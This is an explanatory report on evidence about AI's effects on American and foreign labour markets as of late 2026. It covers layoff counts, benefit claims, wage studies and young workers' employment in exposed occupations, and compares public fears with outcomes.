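Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The total for 2026 comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The cuts attributed to AI come from the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025) and, for 2026, from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

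| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Announced job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, while all others halved. AI's share therefore grew partly because other cuts fell, above all in government, where announcements dropped by 92% after the mass dismissals of 2025. Employers have announced 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, when Challenger began to count them separately, and two thirds of these came in the first 11 months of 2026.

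The monthly numbers vary widely because a few large companies can make up most of a month's total. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

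Procter & Gamble said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such a plan covers several years, and a company can carry out part of it by not replacing people who leave. So the count measures planned cuts, and few of the affected workers may have lost their jobs yet.

Even if AI caused all these cuts, and all had already happened, they would be hard to see in national figures. The 2026 total averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.5 million or more people American employers lay off in an ordinary month.

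Whether AI caused these cuts is disputed. Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or crediting AI with cuts they are making for other reasons. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell shareholders that the company has become more efficient. The Budget Lab's finding that the occupational mix was stable added to the suspicion, although cuts on this scale are too small to change the mix much, whatever their cause.

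Companies can also have reasons to leave AI out of their explanations for job cuts. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 during a push into AI, but it said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly. A company that reorganises a department around new software may call this "restructuring", which was the most cited reason for cuts in November 2025. Challenger's count could therefore be too high or too low. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes a sensible demand from Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast that employers who cite AI name the work it changes. If an insurer says that software now handles a given type of claim, instead of mentioning only "AI efficiencies", outsiders can check the statement.

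### Benefit claims in California

Claims for unemployment benefits record job losses regardless of the reasons employers give. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, works with the state's employment department to sort new claims by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI. In June 2026, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues reported in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* that they had found no surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Exposed workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic.

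Claims did rise, however, among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, and they were still elevated in May 2026. The trend for workers with low exposure did not change noticeably. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed workers rose sharply and stayed high. Across the state, they were particularly high in the information industry and in professional services.

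One would expect AI to affect these people first, since they do the coding and writing that people most often use it for. The technology slump also hit them hardest, as interest rates rose and the hiring boom ended around the time ChatGPT appeared. The slump explains the first rise in claims well, but it doesn't explain as well why claims were still high three and a half years later, when most overstaffed companies had had plenty of time to cut the extra jobs. AI may have contributed to the later claims, but the tracker can't separate its effect from the other reasons technology companies were cutting jobs.

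Later figures show no acceleration in benefit claims from exposed occupations. The update for September 2026 reports a modest rise over the previous month, within the usual range. The three-month average fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 when Hyman and colleagues ranked occupations by what AI could do, and from about 71,800 to 65,300 when they ranked them by how people were using it. But the tracker counts benefit claims, so it would miss a freeze on hiring beginners.

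### Earnings and hours in Denmark

The evidence above all comes from comparing occupations, without knowing which workers used AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers whether they used it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They then linked the answers to Denmark's detailed records of every employee's earnings and hours.

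People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. For example, they may be more ambitious and might have gotten a raise anyway. So Humlum and Vestergaard also used difference-in-differences to compare workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not.

They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small sample, which could miss a large effect. Chatbots saved users only about 3% of their working hours, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour Danish working week, and little of that gain showed up in their pay.

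This is the best evidence available on ordinary workers in exposed jobs during the first two years of chatbots. It is less useful for 2026 because the surveys ended before AI agents came into wide use, and a tool that can finish a day's work on its own may affect employment differently from one that drafts emails. Comparing workers who used chatbots with those who didn't would also miss any loss that hit both groups equally, as would happen if chatbots made translation so cheap that every translator's fees fell. Danish workers also have strong unions and collective agreements, which may slow changes in pay.

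### The dispute over pay

Employers may be holding down wages even if they aren't cutting jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used difference-in-differences to compare 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, divided into high and low exposure according to how people were using Claude. After 2023, the highly exposed occupations had a 6.7% "decline in real wage growth" relative to the others, but no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that firms were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

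The wording is ambiguous, but the 6.7% figure appears to mean that exposed workers earn nearly 7% less than they would have without AI. The paper's estimate of the total loss is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of $72,000, which is close to average full-time pay. If the figure instead meant that wage growth was 6.7% slower, growth of 2% a year would fall only to almost 1.9%, a difference too small to notice.

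The results for different groups make this harder to believe. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners showed no significant effect. Yet people use Claude mostly for coding and writing, which are seldom the main work of low-paid service staff. An effect of 24% in so short a time would also be extraordinary for any technology. A more ordinary explanation is the end of a wage surge after the lockdowns, when employers short of staff raised low wages unusually fast. If that surge was stronger in the low-paid jobs that Edlich and Slok class as exposed, its end would look like an effect of AI in the comparison.

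Edlich and Slok describe their estimate as an early causal one, but Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment can't isolate AI's effect from everything else affecting the economy. Edlich and Slok also compared five exposure scores and found that they differed most for occupations in the middle and upper part of the scale, where researchers have to draw the line between high and low exposure.

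*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also found lower pay, without using Apollo's method. It compared jobs at the 10th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 90th. Greater exposure was associated with 4.9% lower wages in official data, again with no detectable change in employment. In private data from the company Revelio, it was associated with 8.71% lower pay in job advertisements and 10.76% lower starting pay. Exposed workers also changed employers less often, and changing employers is a common way to get a raise.

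The official figure comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, the standard American source for pay by occupation. In the September note, Berger raised the proper use of this survey in research on AI exposure and wages. Care is needed because the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds each year's figures from six rounds of data collected over three years. The figures for May 2023 therefore rest mostly on data from before ChatGPT, and a change in pay during 2021 or 2022 can still move the figures for 2024. The survey is useful for comparing nurses' pay with teachers' in a given year, but it is a poor guide to when pay changed. This weakens any study that relies on it to show that wages began to fall after ChatGPT. It doesn't affect the results that Azar and colleagues obtained from Revelio's data, which are also their largest.

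Economists at the Dallas Fed found that wages had not lagged in the industries most exposed to AI. Average weekly wages across the country rose by 7.5% from autumn 2022, before adjusting for inflation. In the most exposed tenth of industries they rose by 8.5%, and in computer systems design by 16.7%, even though employment there had lagged behind the rest of the economy. When the economists plotted wage growth against AI exposure for 205 occupations, the trend line was almost flat.

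These findings can all be true at once. Suppose a software company employs ten senior programmers on $150,000 and ten juniors on $80,000, an average of $115,000. It stops hiring juniors until only five are left, which raises average pay to almost $127,000 even if nobody gets a raise. It then offers the next junior $72,000, so starting pay falls by 10%. The Dallas Fed's averages would show a healthy industry, while data on new hires would show a worsening one. If this is happening, AI has so far had little effect on the pay of people already established in exposed jobs, but has made those jobs harder to get and lowered their starting pay. The starting-pay figures suggest this, but they come from one study, and a weak market for technology staff could also have lowered starting pay.

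### Effects too small or too recent to detect

National figures are too coarse to show small job losses. If each of the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 had left someone permanently unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.08 percentage points, in a labour force of about 170 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate to the nearest tenth of a point, and a monthly change has to be about 0.2 points before it is clearly more than sampling error. Even twice as many losses would not have been detectable in the monthly report. Losses in the millions would be very hard to miss, unless most of the people affected found other work or gave up looking.

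These studies are also limited by how early they were done. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and Apollo's data in 2025, and even the Budget Lab's mid-2026 findings cover workplaces that had only begun to use agents. Employers often change their staffing long after they buy a technology, once they have rearranged the work around it. In the meantime, someone whose tasks have changed completely still counts as employed in the same occupation, whether the job has got better or worse.

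The averages can also hide large job losses in a small group. Suppose one worker in fifty is young and in a highly exposed job, and employment in this group falls by a fifth. Total employment would fall by 0.4% if none of those who lost jobs found other work, and by 0.1% if three quarters did. Neither the index of occupations nor the unemployment rate would change much, so some economists have turned to payroll records that show workers' ages.

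## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. In June 2026, their employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. Employers had hired fewer young people for the exposed jobs but had not laid off more of them. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused, and unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly that summer.

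### The ADP payroll study

The 19% figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of a study by three economists at Stanford University. The title refers to the birds that miners used to detect gas, because young workers may be the first to feel AI's effects. The economists used records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms with more than 26 million American workers. They worked in four steps:

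1. They kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.
2. They assigned each worker an occupation from their job title. About 30% of the records had no title, so where possible they used the same worker's earlier or later records.
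3. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could do or speed up each task, and divided them into five groups. Cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth, and software developers in the most exposed.
4. They set employment in each group to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and followed it to June 2026, separately for each age band.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended up about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

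Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore concluded that AI had not caused widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, too few to affect the total much.

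Employment in an occupation can shrink because fewer people join or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures had slowed since 2022, and that departures of young workers had slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The gap in young workers' employment between these jobs therefore came from hiring, which layoff counts don't measure.

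### Jobs that AI automates and jobs that it assists

If AI caused the gap, it should be wider where people use AI to replace work than where they use it as an aid. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. A request counts as automating if the user hands over the task, and as assisting if the user is learning, checking work or improving a draft with Claude's help.

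Young people's employment growth was lower in occupations where AI was used more to automate tasks. For each standard deviation more of this use, growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, with smaller differences for older workers. Using AI to assist workers had no clear link with young people's employment, but it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

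The study's best evidence that AI is involved is that young people were hurt mainly in jobs where chatbot users hand over whole tasks. Higher interest rates would not obviously cause that pattern. But the tasks people hand over may be routine ones that employers were already cutting or sending abroad. The records of chatbot use also come from one company, whose own AI sorted the requests.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI competes with knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained through experience. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but this link was no longer significant once the economists accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs.

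### The 13%, 16% and 19% figures

The study's headline figure rose from 13% to 16% to 19% in a year, but the 19% isn't comparable with the earlier two because it doesn't control for shocks to each firm. The summary of the first version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI making it harder to enter the labor market?* (2025), gave a 13% relative decline after controlling for these shocks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the same kind of control in the November 2025 version and put the decline at 16%.

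The control compares groups of young workers at the same firm in the same month. Suppose a bank loses 10% of its young analysts and 10% of its young cleaners in a bad year. Analysts are more exposed to AI, but both groups shrank equally, so the bank adds nothing to the estimated gap. If it loses 20% of its young analysts and 10% of its young cleaners, the analysts' relative decline is 11% (1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.9). The control removes the effects of any trouble that affects the whole bank equally, but not those of a change that hurts young analysts at every firm but not cleaners.

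| Version | Data up to | Gap with firm controls | Gap without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | about 7% | 19% |

The figures with firm controls are for the most exposed fifth of jobs. The figures without firm controls compare the most exposed two fifths with the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the 15% later to show how the gap without firm controls had grown.

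With firm controls, the gap shrank in the latest version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved how they matched ADP's job codes to exposure scores and had begun to fill in missing occupations. When they applied the first version's stricter rules about which firms to include, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was only about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The second most exposed fifth still had a significant decline of 11% or 12%. One would expect AI to do the most damage in the most exposed group, but exposure scores are too rough to draw much from the order of the top two.

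The uncontrolled figures also depend on how the economists treated records with missing occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell substantially either way, by 12% with the gaps filled in and by 8% without.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the 19% figure because it requires no modelling choices. It is easier to understand, but it lacks the controls for firms' other troubles that made the earlier figures persuasive. They call their results descriptive, and they wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause.

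### When the gap opened

Without controls, the gap opened in late 2022 or early 2023, which is suspiciously early for AI to be the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, objected in *The Trouble with Timing* that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT was then seven months old, and few employers had had time to reorganise work around it.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted much of this objection. With firm-level controls, they found that the decline became significant only in 2024, and they thought other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier decline.

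If AI did reduce young people's employment, the best available estimate is therefore that this began in 2024. The date is approximate and depends on the controlled estimates, which later proved sensitive to changes in the data. A 2024 start would mean the harm began after public concern jumped in 2023, but at least eight months before the economists first published evidence of it. If the harm began in late 2022 instead, it started at about the same time as the jump in concern.

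Young people's employment in exposed jobs had also been falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. At firms with records since 2018, their employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better than manual and service work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022 exposed jobs were back to roughly their relative position of 2018 and 2019, and they are now about 17 points below it.

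Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped at the old level. This is a good argument that the pandemic isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out another long-term change that was already under way.

### Interest rates and overhiring

To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The margins of error below are calculated from their results.

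| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet considered this a more plausible cause of the decline in entry-level jobs than AI. The rate increases fit the early timing of the decline well, since firms tend to stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive, and people who don't yet have a job suffer first.

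However, the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure to AI. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the gap was 18 points, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity scores are based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

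Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic also fits the timing, but it can't explain most of the gap. The gap was essentially the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations from their analysis, and slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms instead.

Hiring was also weak across the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that young adults are often the first to suffer when hiring slows, because they depend on new vacancies. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. A general hiring slowdown could therefore hit 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs especially hard. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree.

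Weak hiring is a good explanation for why young people in general were struggling, but a weaker one for why those in exposed jobs did worse. The St. Louis Fed's publications differ in emphasis even on why young people in general struggled. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district, around Missouri and Arkansas, to AI-related shifts in labor demand. The share of young people there who had jobs still rose.

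### Remote work

Experienced programmers can work well from home, but beginners learn more slowly without colleagues nearby, so a firm that has gone remote has less reason to hire beginners. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes new research supporting this idea. According to the recruitment company 4 Corner Resources, the researchers attributed 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the rise. Unemployment among more experienced graduates fell slightly.

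The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because jobs that people can do entirely on a screen are often ones AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Adjusting for remote work reduced the overall gap only from 18 to 15 points.

In a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work shrank.

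The two teams used different data. Lambert and Schindler defined junior workers by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. Payroll records show who has a job more reliably than online profiles, which people update when they choose, but ADP's records cover only its customers' employees.

### More graduates, or a worse market for them

If more graduates apply for the same number of jobs, more of them will be unemployed, but that wouldn't reduce the number of young people in those jobs. A surplus of graduates therefore can't explain why young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell.

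Lower demand for graduates, or weaker skills after school and university closures in the pandemic, could explain the fall. Exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Anything that hurt graduates' job prospects would therefore look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 to 9 points and was only weakly significant.

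It is unclear which figure is more accurate. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure, and 18 points is closer to the truth. If graduates were struggling for other reasons, 9 points is closer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the study's findings, but it can't easily account for all of them. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

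### Evidence from outside ADP's records

The study's sample of ADP customers overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and workers in exposed occupations relative to the American economy. It also leaves out new companies, because it includes only firms that stayed in the records throughout. If young programmers left large firms for start-ups, the sample would show them leaving but miss their new jobs.

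Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results from ADP's payroll records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In ADP's records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 13 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

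The two sources agreed closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The difference between the sources came mainly from education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. The Census Bureau also changed how it weighted the survey in 2024, which makes totals from different years hard to compare. Counting respondents without weights gives a gap of nearly 5 points.

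There is good evidence of a gap in the industries where chatbots seem most likely to affect hiring, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans, because the national gap may be much smaller.

### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If AI was keeping graduates out of work, the effect should have been easier to see in summer 2026 than in earlier years, because employers were using much more capable AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covered people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher qualification and were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared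 summer 2026 with earlier summers.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people could do the work from home.

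These results are strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker against a gradual decline. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, when graduates' unemployment was already higher than before the pandemic. If AI had been adding a little to unemployment since 2024, the comparison years would already include some of the effect. The household survey also includes few people in any narrow group, so a modest rise could be real without being statistically significant.

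### How employment can fall while unemployment stays flat

ADP's own figures help to explain how young people can lose ground in some occupations without a rise in unemployment. In November 2022, 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed groups. For every 100 young workers then, the calculation is:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 |
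| Other three groups | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Exposed jobs lost six workers and other jobs gained four, so the total fell by only two. The workers counted in 2022 and 2026 are mostly different people, since someone aged 24 in 2022 was 27 or 28 by 2026. These changes could occur if each year's graduates found fewer openings in software or customer service and took other work instead.

A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant counts as employed. The unemployment rate doesn't show that she earns less than she expected or isn't using her degree. The two missing workers in the table may not be unemployed either. They may be studying, working part-time or working for a firm outside the sample. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that college enrolment can lower the share of young people in work even if no one has failed to find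 a job.

The ADP data also include many young workers without degrees, while Fairlie and Wu looked only at graduates. Hiring could also have fallen among ADP's existing customers while rising elsewhere.

### France, Canada and Sweden

Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, also reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist. Fewer contracts have ended, too. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

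Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Some of these people may have found temporary contracts, so the number out of work may have risen by less. Hiring may also have fallen partly because fewer employees left and firms needed fewer replacements. In France, too, the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring in office jobs at 28% and notes that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

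Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, even among young workers or in jobs where AI could replace people. It used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rates below are from CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

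| Hiring rate | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, jobs with low AI exposure | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Ages 15–29, jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Hiring of young Canadians fell more in the jobs AI was least likely to affect, the reverse of the American and French pattern. But Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth were also affecting the labour market. If these mainly hurt jobs with low exposure to AI, they could hide an effect of AI on more exposed jobs. The Canadian age group also includes teenagers, who seldom compete for the office jobs that 22- to 25-year-old graduates want.

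Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell by almost a quarter, which looks more like the American results. Mehdi warned against attributing the drop to AI, because the hiring rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021 and firms may have hired too many people.

In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that younger people were finding it harder to get jobs in fields related to AI, while employment of older workers in those fields was rising. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. AI could therefore affect who gets hired even if it isn't the main reason for the fall.

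### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies agree most that the job market has become worse for young people mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. In the United States and France, hiring of young people fell while departures also fell. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada, attributes more than 89% of the recent increase in youth unemployment there to weak hiring rather than job losses. This pattern isn't enough to show that AI is the cause, because a weak economy can also make employers stop hiring before they lay people off.

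California is a partial exception. Benefit claims rose there among college-educated workers in highly exposed jobs, which suggests some layoffs as well as a hiring freeze. But those claims came from workers of all ages.

The studies disagree about when the slowdown began. A study of 62 million workers' résumés, summarised by AI World, counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for people to introduce it. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. This is a more direct test than exposure scores, because it compares firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. However, the slowdown began about a year earlier than the one ADP's records show after controlling for firm effects. Early adopters may also have been firms that had hired too many juniors during the boom.

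The studies also disagree about pay. Azar and colleagues found lower starting pay in exposed jobs, which would make sense if employers needed fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link in ADP's records between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay after inflation. ADP's figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, so they would miss cuts to those, but they should show a 10% cut in starting salaries. Unless the results differ because the two sources cover different firms, employers have responded mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by paying new recruits less.

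## How the fears compare with what happened

Many of the fears that Americans have described to pollsters concern the 2030s or 2040s, or have no date, so four years of employment data can test only some of them. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. By late 2026, people were losing jobs to AI far more slowly than those forecasts required, but the final deadlines were still years away.

### Matching each fear to an outcome

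In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 employees how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years, and 18% thought this very or somewhat likely. The share was 23% at organisations that had adopted AI, according to Kemp in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report on a Fox News poll from the next month. About six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs in the country than it created over the next five years, while about seven in ten employed voters had little or no concern about their own jobs.

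| Fear | What would confirm it | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer American jobs in 20 years (McClain and Park) | Fewer jobs than there would have been without AI | 2046 | Too early to tell |
| More jobs eliminated than created in five years (O'Brien and Sanders) | A net loss of jobs because of AI | March 2031 | No net loss visible |
| Own job eliminated within five years (Kemp) | Technology eliminates that person's job | February 2031 | Few people laid off blame AI |
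| Amodei's forecast of one to five years | Unemployment of 10–20%, and half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment of 4.0% |
| People who want work can't find it (Brown and Rothschild) | Weak hiring and long job searches | None, as it concerns the present | Partly true |

The 20-year forecast will be hard to judge even in 2046. If the population grows, the country could have more jobs than today but fewer than it would have had without AI, and nobody can observe how many it would have had. Saad reported that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, but these workers gave no date.

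Gallup's five-year question is more useful, because we can roughly estimate how many jobs would have to go for workers to be right on average. In most of Gallup's surveys, 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job very likely, according to Makridis. Assume that "very likely" means an 80% chance and "somewhat likely" a 50% chance. If 3.5% of workers give the first answer and 14.5% the second, technology would have to eliminate about 10% of jobs in five years (0.035 × 0.8 + 0.145 × 0.5). With about 160 million people in work, that is 16 million jobs, or nearly 270,000 a month.

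Actual losses seem to be much lower. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, reports that American employers laid off 1.9 million people in March 2026. When Gallup asked people unemployed because of a layoff to explain the main reason in their own words, 1% named AI or automation. If that share held for everyone laid off, about 19,000 people a month would be losing jobs mainly to AI or automation, a fourteenth of the number that workers' fears imply. Even if "somewhat likely" means only a 25% chance, the fears imply nine times as many losses as this estimate.

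The 1% may be too low. Many people mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and James and Pendell point out that AI could have influenced such decisions without anyone telling the workers. Employers can also eliminate a job when its holder retires or moves to another department. But the gap is so large that losses would have to speed up a great deal before 2031 for these workers to be right on average.

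In AP-NORC's 2017 survey, 19% of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that someone in their household would lose a job to technology within ten years. Pollsters could find out how many were right by surveying the same people again in 2027.

Dario Amodei made his forecast in May 2025, and its shortest horizon, one year, has passed without mass unemployment. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise six points in three and a half years. It rose five points in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis, so there is enough time, but it would take a shock of that size. The nearest measure for his prediction about entry-level jobs is ADP's payroll records, which show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. It would have to fall 44% from its June 2026 level to reach half its November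 2022 level by May 2030.

Amodei said only that AI *could* do this, so low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly contradict him, though people who had planned around his forecast could fairly call it a bad one. It is too early to judge the forecast. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, rated it "unlikely" in March 2026, two months before the earliest date he gave.

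### The 27% who know of a job lost to AI

In a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 27% believed that they (3%) or someone they knew (24%) had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Another 61% knew nobody who had lost a job this way. Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab ran the poll from 29 July to 4 August (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*).

The 27% is sometimes taken as a sign that young people greatly exaggerate AI's effects. Talev set it against research suggesting that "the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller". But the share of people who know of a loss is always much larger than the share who suffer one, because each person knows many others. If someone knows *n* people, and each of them has the same chance *p* of having lost a job to AI, then

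chance of knowing at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 27% gives the rate of job loss that would produce the poll's answer. The last column shows that rate applied to about 270 million American adults.

| People each respondent knows | Rate of job loss needed | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.21% | about 570,000 |
| 300 | 0.10% | about 280,000 |
| 600 | 0.05% | about 140,000 |

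Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted about 214,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI since 2023, a figure within this range. So more than a quarter of young adults could be telling the truth about someone they know, even while AI's effect on national employment remained too small to measure.

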